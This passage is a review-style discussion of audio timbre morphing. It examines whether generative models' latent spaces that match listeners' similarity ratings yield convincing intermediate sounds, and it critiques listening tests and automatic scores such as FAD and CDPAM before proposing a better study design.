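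When the same researchers compared three timbre VAEs, a very similar model had overlapping timbre groups and crooked paths in its latent space. Listeners could evidently still follow interpolations from such a model, so a latent space with these features does not necessarily produce confusing morphs.

The test was favourable, though, because Cameron and Blackwell chose effects that the model reproduced well. Listeners had rated its reproductions of "shimmer" 4.96 out of 5 for similarity to the original, compared with 2.74 for "stutter". Averaging 20 people's placements also removes many individual mistakes. Listeners can also put sounds in the right order without finding the steps even or the sounds attractive.

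Chen, Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the gap between encoder and decoder in *Guitar Tone Morphing by Diffusion-based Model* (2025). They used three diffusion models to morph between guitar tones, for example from clean to heavily distorted. They tried each model without fine-tuning, with one fine-tuned denoising network, and with a blend of two such networks. Twenty listeners rated how natural and smooth the morphs sounded, from 1 to 5.

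| Model | Without tuning | One tuned network | Two tuned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 3.17 | 1.07 | 3.03 |
| AudioLDM2 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 3.23 |
| MusicLDM | 1.97 | 3.70 | 1.20 |

The versions in the first two columns share an encoder and differ only in the later stages. Each recording therefore has the same latent point in both versions, and any alignment score based on those points would also be the same. Yet from the first column to the second, the average rating fell by 2.1 points for AudioLDM and rose by 1.7 for MusicLDM. An alignment score could not have predicted which version of either system listeners would prefer.

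A tenth system, spherical interpolation in the latent space of Music2Latent, had the highest rating, 4.3. Music2Latent also did well when Tian and colleagues compared models with timbre ratings. The high rating is consistent with alignment helping, but it is only one case, and listeners may instead have preferred Music2Latent's clearer sound. Music2Latent can use recordings sampled at 44.1 kHz, while most of the diffusion models needed 16 kHz, which removes the highest frequencies.

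Chen and colleagues also scored the output of all ten systems with CDPAM, a learned measure of audio similarity. Lower CDPAM distances were only loosely associated with higher ratings. The rank correlation was 0.45, which is not significant for ten systems. It would be 0.87 without one system, MusicLDM with two tuned networks, which had the best CDPAM distance (0.08) but an average rating of only 1.20. There is no good reason to exclude that system, because an automatic score is most useful for detecting failures like this one.

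In *Latent Space Interpolation for Music Transitions*, Rydén (2026) compared two ways of moving from one song to the next. One was spherical interpolation in the latent space of the EnCodec codec, and the other was an ordinary crossfade, in which one song fades out while the other fades in. People preferred the two about equally often, and many had no preference. The abstract gives N = 14 without making clear whether this counts listeners or transitions, but a test that small could miss a real difference in either case. The result is also weak evidence about timbre, because two songs may overlap pleasantly during a transition, but a morph between a flute and a trumpet should not sound like two players.

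### Fused sounds and good sounds

*Mix2Morph* (Chu, Flores-García and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that combine two everyday sounds, such as the behaviour of a barking dog with the timbre of a car horn. Each of the 25 listeners heard 80 results, 20 from each system. They labelled each result a morph, a mix or a single concept, and separately rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the description.

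| System | Labelled a morph | Average rating | Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix2Morph | 77% | 3.52 | 1.220 |
| Simple mixing | At most 36% | 3.13 | 1.293 |
| Latent granular resynthesis | 71% | 2.09 | 1.290 |
| MorphFader | 35% | 1.73 | 1.430 |

Latent granular resynthesis keeps the timing of one sound and takes spectral content from another through a codec's latent space. Listeners heard most of its results as morphs but rated them poorly. They rated simple mixing much better, although they labelled 64 percent of its results as mixes. Listeners can therefore hear a sound as a blend of two sources and still rate it poorly, so asking only about quality may not show whether they heard a blend.

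Computed scores can also fail to distinguish fused sounds from simple mixtures. Chu and colleagues measured how equally each result matched the descriptions of its two sources. Simple mixing scored highest of the four systems (0.690, compared with 0.648 for Mix2Morph), because a recording that contains both sounds can match both descriptions without fusing them.

Dixit, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Perceptually Relevant Temporal Envelope Morphing*, studied what listeners expect from a morph between two sounds with different rhythms. They built sequences of short tones by hand, and 20 listeners rated from 0 to 5 how appropriate each one was as a morph between two others. As a morph between a four-tone sequence and an eight-tone one, a six-tone sequence averaged 4.30 and a five-tone one 3.40. Playing the two originals one after the other scored 2.75.

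Listeners also preferred midpoints for the spacing of the tones (4.20) and for their start times (4.35). The instructions described a morph as a blend with features of both sounds, which may have encouraged this preference.

The researchers then trained a network to follow these rules and compared its results with the rules, not with listeners' judgments. Averaging two latent points and decoding the result gave an average error of 0.069, slightly worse than mixing the loudness contours (0.063). Their network kept the same encoder and decoder but learned which latent point to decode. Its overall error was 0.062, and its error for the timing of tones fell from 0.099 to 0.077. The decoder could therefore produce intermediates with better timing than those on the straight path between the two latent points.

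*SoundMorpher* (Niu, Zhang and Martin, 2024) also changes how a model moves between two sounds. It interpolates within a diffusion model and searches for slider positions at which the sound changes by equal amounts. Niu and colleagues call the result perceptually uniform, but they measure change by the difference between spectrograms and evaluate the morphs with computed scores rather than listeners. On 50 pairs of musical excerpts, the search reduced the standard deviation of the CDPAM distances between steps from 0.065 to 0.045. Both spectrogram distances and CDPAM matched timbre ratings poorly in Tian and colleagues' comparison, so the steps may still sound unequal.

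### Bad paths with good scores

In *Sobolev Norms in Neural Embeddings Measure Audio Morphing Regularity*, Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores can detect a bad morph. They used a simulated drum whose sound changes from metallic to wooden as its damping increases. In the even path, the logarithm of the damping rises in equal steps. In one bad path, nearly all the sounds stay close to the metallic end, and the last ones jump to the wooden end. In another, each sound is at the right distance from the start but in a random direction, so it may not resemble the target.

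| Score | Even path | Late jump | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distance from the start with slider position (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Total distance between consecutive sounds (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.15 |
| Average size of a step (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| New score, position only (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| New score, position and rate of change (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 2.59 |

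The total distance does not reveal the jump because the steps along a straight line add up to the same length however unevenly they are spaced. The correlation with distance from the start does not detect the random directions because it does not depend on direction. Niu and colleagues report the total, the average and how much the steps vary, and the last of these should reveal a jump.

The new score compares the whole path *f* with an ideal path *g*, which runs straight from start to end in equal steps:

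distance = ‖*f* − *g*‖ + ‖*f*′ − *g*′‖

The first part measures how far the path is from the ideal one. The second compares the two paths' rates of change, *f*′ and *g*′, so it also responds to sudden jumps and changes of direction.

The score detects both kinds of bad path, but its results depend on how the embedding represents the sounds. Chasle Cauchy and colleagues chose a large version of MERT because the even path was straightest and most regular in that embedding. The path was slightly less regular in LAION-CLAP than in MFCCs, although LAION-CLAP agreed slightly better with timbre ratings. An embedding that orders instruments well may therefore not represent a gradual change as a straight path. The researchers checked the synthesized sounds only informally by ear and left comparison with listeners' judgments of morphs to future work.

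### Hearing a switch of instrument

Even a path that changes evenly in every acoustic feature can sound uneven, because listeners also recognize instruments. Siedenburg and colleagues found that dissimilarity ratings reflect the kind of instrument as well as the sound. Suppose six sounds lead from a flute to a trumpet in acoustic steps of 1 unit, and a change of instrument adds 2 units to the perceived difference. If the third sound seems like a flute and the fourth like a trumpet, the perceived steps are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1. The musician would hear a jump in the middle of the slider, even though every feature changes perfectly linearly.

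A sudden change in what people call a sound is not enough to show such a jump, because people may call everyone above a certain height "tall" and still see small differences above and below that height. Researchers therefore also test whether listeners can tell neighbouring sounds apart. If perception is categorical, listeners do this better when the two sounds fall on opposite sides of the boundary than when both are on the same side.

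In a well-known 1974 study, Cutting and Rosner reported that listeners heard tones as either plucked or bowed, depending on the attack time, and were best at telling tones apart near the boundary between the two. Rosen and Howell later measured the tones and found that the attack times did not increase in the equal steps intended. When they used correctly spaced tones, the advantage at the boundary disappeared.

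Grey's work with tones interpolated acoustically between instruments is only weak evidence that listeners hear a gradual change. The tones' positions on the brightness dimension closely followed their spectral centroids, but that could also happen if listeners heard a sudden switch.

The guitar test by Cameron and Blackwell provides better evidence of gradual change. Listeners put the steps in nearly the right order, which they could hardly have done if all the sounds on one side of a boundary had seemed the same. But those sounds were effects applied to one instrument. Listeners may react more strongly to a change from one familiar source to another, such as from a flute to a trumpet.

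### Fréchet Audio Distance and timbre traits

Developers of audio generators often report the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which Modrzejewski and colleagues describe as having long been the default automatic measure. To compute it, they embed a reference set of real recordings and a test set of generated ones, and describe each set by a Gaussian distribution. *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) gives the formula as

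FAD = ‖μᵣ − μₜ‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₜ − 2√(ΣᵣΣₜ))

Here μᵣ and μₜ are the average embeddings of the reference and test sets, and Σᵣ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the embeddings spread out. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula becomes (μᵣ − μₜ)² + (σᵣ − σₜ)², where σ is the standard deviation. A low FAD means the two sets have similar averages and spread.

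Fréchet audio distance (FAD) can be misleading for morphs because it compares only the mean and spread of each set of embeddings. Suppose the reference set contains equal numbers of flutes at 0 and trumpets at 1, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A slider that produces only flutes in its first half and only trumpets in its second half has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FAD is 0. Morphs spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29 and a FAD of about 0.04. Since a lower FAD counts as better, the measure ranks the sudden jump above the even morph.

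Niu and colleagues used FAD in much this way, comparing morphs with the original recordings. For piano and guitar, SoundMorpher scored 5.21 and a conventional method scored 24.73. This large difference probably reflects sound quality, but it does not show that SoundMorpher's middle sounds were halfway between the two instruments.

FAD predicts listeners' judgments better with some embeddings than with others. In the test by Chu and colleagues, the systems with the best and worst FAD of the four were also the ones listeners rated highest and lowest. But simple mixing and latent granular resynthesis had almost the same FAD (1.293 and 1.290), while their average ratings differed by more than a point. The rank correlation is 0.8, which means little with only four systems.

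FAD also doesn't show what is wrong with a sound. *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* (Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues, June 2026) presents a way to estimate 20 qualities of a sound, such as woody, airy and brassy. The training data came from 243 musicians who had imagined typical instrument sounds and rated them on each quality. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict the average ratings from CLAP embeddings of recordings of 31 instruments.

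For instruments left out of training, the predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.66. Measuring how close each recording lay to the word in CLAP's latent space gave a correlation of only 0.10, so the embeddings contained much more information about timbre than their distances to words reflected. Individual musicians' ratings correlated with the averages at 0.70, but a predictor could exceed this because averages are more reliable than one person's ratings. The 0.66 also combines all 20 qualities, so part of it may arise because musicians rate certain qualities higher for most instruments.

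Chasle Cauchy and colleagues applied the predictor to TokenSynth, a neural synthesizer, with text, recordings or both as input. It ranked the three conditions in the same order as FAD, but the differences were not significant, and two rankings of three conditions would match by chance one time in six. More usefully, it identified the wood block as TokenSynth's worst imitation, with the largest errors in the "woody" and "percussive" qualities. Such a predictor could show whether sounds along a slider become less "airy" as they become more "brassy". But they tested it only on imitations of known instruments, so its estimates for sounds in between may be wrong.

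### A test of the connection

None of these studies scores several generative models against listeners' similarity ratings and also asks listeners to judge the intermediate sounds those models generate. A brief search found no other study that does both.

Two studies of the DX7 each address part of this question, but their results cannot be combined. Braun and Finkelstein measured how well their audio encoder agrees with timbre ratings, but their system retrieves existing presets instead of generating new ones, and they did not test it with users. SPINVAE-2 generates new presets and includes a listening test, but it has no audio encoder, so it cannot embed the timbre benchmark's recordings. Testing its agreement with listeners would require new similarity ratings of DX7 sounds.

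A better study would use at least eight models that have both an encoder and a decoder. Researchers could choose 16 instrument notes that are absent from every model's training data and have equal pitch, loudness and duration. One group of listeners would rate the similarity of all 120 pairs, and the researchers would compute each model's triplet agreement from the latent space in which it interpolates. Comparing the ratings from two halves of the group would give a noise ceiling.

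A second group would hear the midpoint of the same 20 pairs from every model, or 160 sounds in all. For each sound, they would answer three questions:

- Does it sound like one source or two?
- Could it be a real instrument?
- Is it more like the first original or the second?

The last question tests whether a sound is halfway between the two originals without using a rating scale, because listeners should choose each original about half the time if it is. For the second question, the researchers should include recordings of real but unfamiliar instruments, so that listeners cannot just reject everything they do not recognize. They should also play each model's reproductions of the original notes, since a decoder that reproduces a flute badly will probably make a bad midpoint too. All sounds should have the same sampling rate.

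The main result would be the rank correlation between the models' alignment scores and listeners' acceptance of the models' midpoints. With eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The threshold falls to about 0.65 with ten models and about 0.45 with 20. Adding listeners or pairs of notes would make each model's scores more precise but would not lower these thresholds, which depend on the number of models. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

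Even a high correlation would not show that alignment improves midpoints, because better training data could improve both. To test for a causal effect, researchers could train the same model several times at each of several levels of perceptual regularization and have the same listeners judge the resulting midpoints. They would also need to check whether any change in acceptance came from better or worse reproduction of the original notes.

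They should also score each latent space twice, once as it is and once after an unrestricted linear fit to the ratings. Stretching the space linearly can change the first score but leaves the second score and every straight-line morph unchanged, so the second score is the more logical predictor of how those morphs will sound. But this comparison would need either far more than 120 rated pairs or models with only a few latent dimensions.
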